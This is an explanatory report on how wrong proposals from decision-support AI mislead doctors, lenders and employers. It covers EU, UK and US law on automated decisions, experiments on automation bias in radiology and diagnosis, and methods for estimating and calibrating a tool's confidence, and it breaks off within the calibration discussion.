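# Controls that keep wrong AI proposals from misleading human decision makers

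## How decision support differs from automated decision-making

Decision-support AI gives a person a proposal, score or ranking, and the person makes the decision. Doctors use it when choosing treatments, lenders when assessing loan applications, and employers when sorting job candidates. In automated decision-making, the system's output determines the outcome without meaningful human involvement. European data protection law restricts automated decisions and gives rights to the people affected by them, so organisations have a legal reason to know which kind of system they are using. The distinction also matters in practice, because organisations commonly keep a person in the process to catch the system's errors, which works only if the person notices them.

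A wrong proposal can lead people away from an answer they would have reached alone. People who have learned to distrust a tool may also discard its correct answers. Some controls against these errors change what the tool shows, for example by withholding doubtful proposals or by displaying the tool's confidence and the evidence behind an answer. Others change the work around the tool, so that people form a view before they see the proposal, or have the time, training and authority to disagree with it.

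### One case from input to effect

A hospital might use a tool that checks chest scans for signs of a tumour. The input is one patient's scan. The tool produces a proposal, which is the answer, score or recommended action it gives for that one case. Here the proposal is "tumour suspected" or "no tumour suspected". The decision maker is the person who receives the proposal and decides the case, in this example a radiologist. The radiologist looks at the scan and the proposal, and perhaps at the patient's history and an earlier scan, and forms a judgment. The final decision is to call the patient back for a biopsy or to close the case. The effect is what then happens to the patient, which may be a biopsy, a treatment or a tumour that keeps growing.

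Automated decision-making removes the human judgment between proposal and decision. The hospital's software would book the biopsy or send the all-clear letter as soon as the tool had classified the scan. The same model, with the same accuracy, could be used for either decision support or automated decision-making. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the shorter sequence in lending and similar fields: an organisation collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold on the score determines the outcome.

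Automated decision-making (ADM) may still involve people at other points in the process. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a bank whose system analyses customers' spending and repayment history and decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit. Staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) treats this as a decision without meaningful human involvement. The engineers who designed the system do not change that, because they finished their work before anyone applied for credit, and neither do clerks who only enter the data. In the ICO's contrasting example, an employer's clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning.

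Software can make decisions or support them regardless of how advanced it is. According to the ICO's *What is ADM?*, automated decision-making need not involve AI or complex algorithms. A simple scoring formula can determine an outcome, and a very large model can serve as decision support. However, the ICO does not count all automation as automated decision-making. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts and its software only applies that rule, the business made the decision and the software did not evaluate anyone.

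### A tool that is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans

Invented figures can show how human judgment both corrects errors and introduces them. Suppose the tool classifies 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. The radiologist follows 95% of the right proposals and 60% of the wrong ones. Only two answers are possible, so rejecting a wrong proposal produces a right decision and rejecting a right proposal produces a wrong one.

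| | Radiologist follows the proposal | Radiologist rejects the proposal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal is right | 855 right decisions | 45 wrong decisions (underreliance) | 900 |
| Proposal is wrong | 60 wrong decisions (overreliance) | 40 right decisions | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The radiologist corrected 40 of the tool's errors but introduced 45 of her own, so the final decisions are right in 855 + 40 = 895 cases. The tool alone would have been right in 900.

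The decision makers followed a wrong proposal 60 times (overreliance) and rejected a right one 45 times (underreliance). Their final decision differed from the proposal 85 times (overrides). The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that matched the proposal, was 91.5%.

Appropriate reliance means telling right proposals from wrong ones and acting on the difference. The radiologist does this to some extent, since she rejects 40% of the wrong proposals and only 5% of the right ones. But right proposals outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so she rejects 45 right proposals and only 40 wrong ones. If *a* is the share of right proposals that she follows and *b* the share of wrong ones, the number of right final decisions is 900*a* + 100(1 − *b*). This exceeds the tool's 900 only when 1 − *b* is more than nine times 1 − *a*. With *a* at 95%, she would have to follow fewer than 55 of the 100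 wrong proposals to beat the tool.

The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on its results. If a tool were wrong on only 10 scans in 1,000, a radiologist who corrected all 10 errors but also wrongly rejected 5% of the correct proposals would introduce about 50 new errors, more than the tool would have made alone.

The agreement rate alone shows little of this. A radiologist who overrode 85 scans picked at random would have the same 91.5% agreement rate but make only about 832 right decisions. One who overrode every wrong proposal and no right ones would agree in 90% of cases and be right in all 1,000. One who accepted everything would agree in 100% of cases and be right in 900, the same result as automated decision-making, but with a radiologist's time spent on it.

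The total of 895 also counts all errors equally. If the 40 catches were tumours that the tool had missed, and the 45 new errors were unnecessary follow-up appointments, many hospitals would gladly accept the exchange. The figures don't include how many scans the radiologist would classify correctly without the tool, which is needed to tell whether the tool helped her.

Overreliance refers to what happened in a case, whatever the cause. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. But some of the 60 scans may have been so hard to read that the radiologist would have made the same mistake even when working carefully and alone.

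Calibration is the agreement between a tool's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated tool attaches 80% confidence to 200 proposals, about 160 of them should be right. Withholding, also called abstention, means showing no proposal when the tool is likely to be wrong. Cognitive forcing is a step that makes the decision maker think about the case before accepting a proposal, such as writing down their own reading of a scan first. In daily use, nobody knows at the time which proposals are wrong, so a hospital may insert seeded cases, which pair a known answer with a deliberately wrong proposal, to test whether the decision maker notices the error.

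### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The radiologist who accepts every proposal signs each decision, but the outcomes are the same as if the tool had decided alone. The label "decision support" therefore does not establish what kind of process an organisation is running. European law has had to deal with this situation, mostly in credit and employment.

According to Rijo, a French law of 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that assess human behaviour solely on automated processing, and an EU directive of 1995 turned this limit into a more general right. Since May 2018, the rule has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 applies when a decision about a person is "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling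 means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, work performance or ability to pay.

Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Health data is subject to stricter conditions, which a hospital would have to meet before letting the scan tool decide who comes back for a biopsy.

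Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", a phrase that Rijo quotes. But according to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, the common understanding in the market was that a human step at the end of a credit application kept Article 22 from applying, even if the person relied heavily on an automated score.

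The Court of Justice of the European Union upset that understanding on 7 December 2023. The case began when a lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

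The Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it establishes a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a score below what the bank required led to refusal "in almost all cases", and concluded that a score with such a "determining role" in the granting of credit is itself a decision.

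The Court also argued that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the logic behind her score, because it would not be the one deciding. The bank might owe her that explanation but generally could not give it, because it does not have the information. Rijo reports that in February 2025, in case C-203/22, the same court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that claims trade secrecy must put the claim before the competent authority or court and cannot use it to refuse an answer.

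The ruling classifies only the production of the score and leaves open whether the bank employee's own decision was solely automated. It also sets no percentage above which reliance on the score becomes strong. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, a factual finding about the lender's conduct makes the score a decision. It seems to follow that the same score can be an automated decision for a lender who nearly always follows it and a piece of information for a lender who gives it little weight. A supplier therefore cannot settle the question by writing "for decision support only" in a contract.

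The judgment also does not establish that a high agreement rate proves automation. The finding about the bank was only that low scores led to refusals, and an overall agreement rate can hide such a pattern by including cases in which the lender used more discretion. Agreement can also be sound, since a careful person using a tool that is right 99% of the time should agree with it nearly always. The ICO took account of this in April 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). It warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the outputs and also cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed them.

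### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The UK Parliament has since written the idea into statute. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation kept after Brexit, with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

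The new articles also change the default from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox describes it in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation may now take significant decisions by automated means if it informs people about them and enables them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. To remove the radiologist from the decision, the hospital would still need either explicit consent or both a contractual or legal ground and a substantial public interest.

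The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined, though ministers may make regulations that specify cases which do or do not qualify. For the present the most detailed reading is the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026. In it the ICO says that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
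- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The list is open-ended, and the ICO expects people to apply it every time they make a decision about someone, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If the hospital's radiologist looked at 50 of the 1,000 scans and the tool decided the rest, the other 950 patients would have had no human involvement in their cases. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Organisations should also keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

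The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who could reject proposals but never looks at them would appear to meet this test, whereas the general test, as the ICO reads it, requires the review to take place.

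Even the stricter test concerns the conditions under which people decide and sets no standard for how often they must be right. The radiologist in the example could meet every factor on the ICO's list and still follow 60 of the 100 wrong proposals. A person can therefore be meaningfully involved in the legal sense and still rely on the tool far too much, though people probably could not correct it regularly without the authority, knowledge and timing that the ICO describes.

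The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decision-making was still a draft as of the latest available evidence. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO had indicated that a final version would follow that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, the ICO still described the guidance as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is due later and is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to the Mondaq article.

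The clearest evidence that organisations mistake automated decision-making for decision support comes from employers. Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated tools in recruitment. Many described the tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, but the regulator's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes the regulator's main finding, that many employers using automated recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". The ICO itself says only "likely", and thirty employers are too few to yield a rate for all recruiters, let alone for hospitals or banks. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) similarly refers to evidence that organisations implement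 meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

In recruitment, it is easy to mistake automated decision-making for decision support. Suppose a tool ranks 500 applications and a manager carefully reads only the top 20. The manager decides about those 20 applicants, but the other 480 are rejected on their ranking alone.

### The US test for clinical software

US law draws a different line for clinical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's current guidance on this exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. It is non-binding and explains how the agency interprets the statute.

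Software is exempt from being classed as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria. It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain kinds of signal, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work with the sort of medical information doctors discuss, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines. Its purpose must be to support or provide recommendations to a health professional. And it must let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they are not the main thing the professional relies on when deciding about a patient.

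The FDA recommends that software meet the independent review requirement by stating, in the product or its labelling, the intended users and patients, the inputs it needs, and, in plain language, how it was developed and tested. The description should let professionals judge whether the patients in the underlying data resemble their own. For each case, the output should show what is known and unknown, including missing or unexpected input values. A doctor who sees that an antibiotic tool had no record of the patient's recent hospital stays has a specific reason to doubt its recommendation. The FDA also cautions against information overload and advises developers to put the most relevant information first.

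The scan tool in the running example analyses medical images, so it remains a device however well the radiologist can check its reasoning. In one of the FDA's own examples, software takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a diagnostic recommendation for the radiologist to revise. The agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements for this software, provided that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the software analyses the image to produce the findings itself, it stays under FDA oversight. A radiologist makes the final decision in both versions, so device status does not show that a process is automated.

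The American and British tests can thus produce different results for the same workplace. The FDA's criterion of independent review depends on whether the maker intends the software to let doctors examine the basis of its recommendations, which the agency can assess from the design and labelling before any doctor has used it. The software's status doesn't change if a doctor could examine the basis of each recommendation but never does, whereas that doctor's conduct is central to the UK test. In the US, a manufacturer whose software fails the criteria must bring it into line with FDA requirements for medical devices, while in the UK an organisation that lacks meaningful human involvement in its significant decisions owes safeguards to the people it decides about.

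The FDA does consider how people behave under time pressure. It holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the independent-review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for such a review. The FDA may not actively oversee a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but it does actively oversee one that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours.

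The FDA bases this on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. It considers this tendency stronger when a situation calls for urgent action, and it distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, as when the radiologist orders a biopsy because the tool wrongly reported a tumour. An error of omission is failing to act because the tool gave no prompt, as when the radiologist misses a tumour that is visible on the scan but that the tool did not report.

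## How a wrong proposal changes a person's decision

When an AI tool shows a radiologist its proposal as she reads a scan, she has an answer before she has finished looking. She must decide how much further to look and, if she disagrees with the proposal, whether to keep her own reading. A wrong proposal can mislead her in either decision. The tool can also mislead her by flagging nothing, if she assumes this means there is nothing to find.

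The FDA distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (missing what the tool did not flag). Both fall under the standard definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues, who define it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software). Most experiments record only people's answers, so they cannot show whether the tool replaced the person's own search.

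### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people start from that answer and adjust away from it. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020) explains that adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop once they reach an answer that seems plausible. Suppose a tool estimates that 60% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, when the true figure is 30%. A pathologist who thinks 60% is too high might lower it only to 45%, the first figure that seems plausible to her, and so still be 15 points too high after overriding the tool.

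Researchers often measure this pull as the weight of advice, (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*), where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. If the pathologist's initial estimate was 30%, her weight of advice is (45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the tool, and 1 would mean she adopted its figure.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate shown. In a statistical model based on the same idea as the weight of advice, the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did.

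A weight of about one half can be reasonable, because averaging two independent, honest estimates is usually sensible, and the AI improved the experts' performance overall. The harm comes from cases that the experts judged correctly alone but got wrong after seeing inaccurate advice. Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of these reversals at about 7% and cite a review that found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

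### Looking for evidence that fits

A proposed answer also affects where people look. If the tool reports a tumour in the upper left lung, the radiologist may study that area until she finds a shadow she would otherwise have passed over. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Do as AI say* that a proposed diagnosis can direct physicians' attention to features consistent with it. They point out that physicians typically ask a colleague after first reviewing a case themselves, whereas a tool may give its answer before that review. The effect on attention is their interpretation of the diagnoses in their experiment, since they did not track what the physicians examined.

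People's decisions can also shape the evidence they see later. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The instructions said that an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and saw at once whether the patient recovered. The classification was wrong, because the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% in both groups.

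The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the "lowly sensitive" group. Their average rating for the second group was therefore about right, but they still withheld a useful drug from nearly half of those patients.

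At these average rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them received the drug. Counting recoveries would therefore have made the AI's classification look right. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

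In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both. Recovery rates no longer differed between the groups, but about 16 recoveries followed a dose in the first group and about 8 in the second. People often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, which may explain the difference in ratings. Physicians who gave more doses also tended to rate the drug higher, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

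The task was much simpler than clinical work. The physicians had no patient histories and only two options, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, so they may reasonably have assumed that it had. For reasons like these, Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. In the first experiment, they also asked the physicians how reliable the AI seemed, and the answers did not predict how the physicians dosed their patients. An organisation that surveys its staff's trust in a tool may therefore learn little about how they use it.

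### Saving the effort of checking

Checking takes time and usually confirms the proposal. A radiologist who checked every proposal from the tool in the earlier example would find nothing wrong in 900 of 1,000 cases. If she stops checking, she saves time every day, but a few patients are harmed, and the harm may go unnoticed for years. According to Rastogi and colleagues, some psychologists therefore see adjusting too little from an anchor as a rational trade-off between time and accuracy.

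The effort needed to check a proposal depends on its form. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it. Sánchez (2026) argues in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that checking a diagnosis written out in a paragraph may take nearly as much reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to a tool's output when it is harder to verify. Fluent text from a large language model may add to the problem because it spares the reader the work of forming an alternative, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026). This is plausible, but the paper is a review and did not test the effect of fluency in an experiment.

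People also accept proposals that they do not fully trust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less on average than the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. According to the paper, they may have done so to save effort or because the recommendations were hard to verify. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice when classifying images. Specialists may find it easier to check proposals on a familiar task, or may see less need for them.

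Time pressure makes it harder to check an AI's proposal. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the image patches, and the experts gave the AI's figure more weight on those patches. The limit did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did, their final estimates were further from the truth. Earlier research on time pressure is mixed, and some studies found that people relied less on automation when time was short.

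### Doubting one's own judgement

A person may also reach the right answer alone and then abandon it after seeing a wrong proposal. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) measured this in radiography by recording participants' answers before and after they saw AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 among students. Participants had already given their own answers, so the loss did not come from a failure to form a view.

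Whether a person defers to a tool depends partly on how their trust in it compares with their confidence in themselves. In the pathology experiment, experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while working with the AI relied on it more. Agreement with the tool may have made them feel surer. If so, a radiologist's confidence after seeing a proposal is weak evidence that she checked it.

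People who doubt a proposal may still follow it. Physicians in a study by Gaube and colleagues were less confident in their wrong diagnoses, but many had still followed the bad advice.

### Missing what the tool did not flag

A tool can cause errors of omission even if its output contains no false statement. When it marks suspicious areas on a scan, the unmarked areas can look safe by comparison, so a reader may search them less carefully or dismiss what she sees there.

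Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They interpreted 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers alone (about ten) and 39% with the AI (five or six).

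The readers' eyes also settled on these images slightly less often, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. Detection fell by almost half, so this drop of about 6% probably explains only part of the decline. Readers may also have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 cases without cancer that the AI had wrongly flagged, the median reader was right 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI. Only two did so when the AI showed three prompts with scores between 10% and 35%. The low scores may have reassured the readers, or they may have remembered the image, since everyone read the cases without AI first. The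 study shows that missing prompts can mislead experienced readers, but it cannot show how often this happens in routine screening, because it had only ten readers and a test set deliberately filled with AI errors.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students to prescribe medicines for nine clinical scenarios with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts. They measured omission errors (failing to notice a prescribing error) separately from commission errors (accepting a false alert), and compared both with work without alerts. Compared with no alerts, a correct system reduced omission errors by 38% to 47%, depending on task difficulty and interruptions, and an incorrect system increased them by 25% to 33%. Students also accepted false alerts, with commission error rates of 52% to 66%.

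### Wrong suggestions and experience in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms by BI-RADS category, the standard scale for describing breast images and deciding what to do next. A purported AI system suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

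| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost equally well. Experience made a difference mainly when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced group, with more than 15 years in the job on average, then gave the wrong category in over half of the cases. That group had only five readers, so its figure is less certain than the others. The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

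The table does not show how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because the radiologists never read the images without the system, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Right suggestions may have helped the least experienced group reach 79.7%, so its drop of about 60 points with wrong suggestions may reflect both the loss of that help and actual harm. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a radiologist could choose a wrong one that the system had not suggested. In the main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez considers far above the error rate of systems in clinical use.

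A smaller study that included unaided reading supports the finding about experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. On these scans, inexperienced readers correctly gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false AI finding. Moderately experienced readers gave that rating 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, and very experienced readers gave it 19 times in both conditions. Experience can therefore protect people fully in some tasks, though a study this small can't show which ones.

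### Physicians trained in AI literacy

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

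Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Participants with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. The error-free group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so most of them saw the recommendations by choice.

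The averages probably understate the effect in the cases with planted errors, because physicians in that group received good advice on the other three cases. If they did as well on those three as the comparison group did, the entire unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came from the half of the cases with errors, where the gap would be about 23 points.

The comparison group received error-free advice, however, so the trial does not measure harm relative to no advice. If the physicians would have scored 80% alone, the flawed recommendations lowered their score by about 7 points and the error-free ones raised it by 5. If they would have scored 73% alone, the flawed recommendations did no net harm, and the whole gap between the groups is the benefit of error-free advice. Some indirect evidence suggests that this benefit was small. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, physicians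 scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those physicians worked on other cases and had to query the model themselves, so their result cannot show how the physicians in this trial would have scored alone.

The trial also had no untrained group. It shows that trained physicians can be misled, but they might have done even worse without the course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial by the same research group, tested behavioural nudges.

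### Whether "automation bias" is the right name

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that the effect resembles that of inaccurate information from any source. On this view, a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might have misled the physicians just as much, and the result would be weak evidence about automation. The trial cannot show whether they are right, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and only its accuracy differed.

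Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the advice the same and changing its source. They would randomly assign physicians to see identical recommendations, some right and some wrong, attributed to an AI system, a senior colleague or a reference work. A control group would receive no advice, so that the researchers could measure how much each recommendation helped or harmed. If wrong advice lowered scores equally whatever its stated source, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. A larger drop when the advice was attributed to the AI would suggest an effect specific to automation. The researchers should also record what physicians look up before they answer, because the definition by Mosier and colleagues includes using advice in place of a search for information, as well as reaching a wrong result.

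Gaube and colleagues showed eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, with written advice that was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses much worse among both the radiologists and the other physicians, and the label made no statistically significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as AI, but they were no better at rejecting it.

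Physicians differed widely. About 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases with inaccurate advice, and another 28% were right in both. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Each person saw only two such cases, so some of this variation must be chance.

The experiments by Vinas and colleagues support the same conclusion. In an earlier version with members of the general public, they did not present the patient classification as an AI's, and participants followed it much as the physicians later did.

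This evidence favours the broader explanation, but it does not rule out an additional effect of automation. Gaube and colleagues had no group without advice, and the lack of a significant difference between the two labels does not prove that they had equal effects. Their experiment also changed only the stated source of the written advice. In practice, a tool may advise on every case for years, unlike a colleague who gives an occasional opinion. If the tool is nearly always right, people could learn to stop checking it, an effect that an experiment with eight cases cannot reproduce.

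Which controls make sense depends on which explanation is right. If physicians follow a wrong referral letter as readily as a wrong AI proposal, warning them about AI addresses only part of the problem, and they also need practice in checking advice from people. Keeping a wrong proposal off the screen would prevent the error under either explanation.

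## Estimating confidence, withholding doubtful proposals and warning the user

To withhold wrong proposals, developers must estimate which ones are likely to be wrong before anyone knows the right answer. They usually attach a confidence score to each proposal. An organisation can then hide proposals with low scores or show them with a warning. Both controls depend on how well the score separates right proposals from wrong ones.

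### Where a confidence figure comes from

A classifier such as the scan tool computes a number for each possible answer and rescales the numbers so that they add up to 100%. If "tumour suspected" gets 92% and "no tumour suspected" gets 8%, developers can use 92% as the confidence in the proposal, which requires no extra computation. But training the model to pick the right category doesn't guarantee that proposals with 92% confidence will be right 92% of the time.

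Language models produce text piece by piece, with a probability for each possible next piece. Developers can use these probabilities to estimate confidence, but they partly reflect wording. For example, a model may split its probability between "heart failure" and "cardiac failure", although the diagnosis is the same. Developers therefore use other methods as well. They can ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, or ask it whether its own answer is true and read off the probability of "true". They can also put the same question to the model 50 times. If 45 answers match, the confidence is 90%, which researchers call self-consistency. Developers can also ask several models and count how many agree.

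None of these methods is dependable yet. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that reliable uncertainty is harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared three of the methods on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Self-consistency correlated with correctness at 0.31, stated confidence at 0.21 and the probability of "true" at 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ranking. With so few questions, the differences could be due to chance. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model got most answers wrong and gave a usable confidence figure for only three, with an average of 92%.

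### Testing calibration

To test calibration, developers need cases with known answers that they did not use in training. They group the proposals by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that was right. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *N* is the total number of cases and *n*ᵦ is the number in group *b*. Suppose a tool gives 90% confidence to 600 proposals, of which 80% are right, and 70% confidence to 400 proposals, of which 70% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

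A confidence figure can have a low calibration error and still not help users find the wrong proposals. The scan tool in the earlier example was right on 900 of 1,000 scans. If it gave every scan 90% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use the figure to find the 100 errors. Suppose instead that it gives 98% confidence to 600 scans, 90% to 200, 80% to 100 and 52% to the last 100, and is right at exactly those rates. It still makes 100 errors, but 48 of them are among the 100 scans with the lowest confidence.

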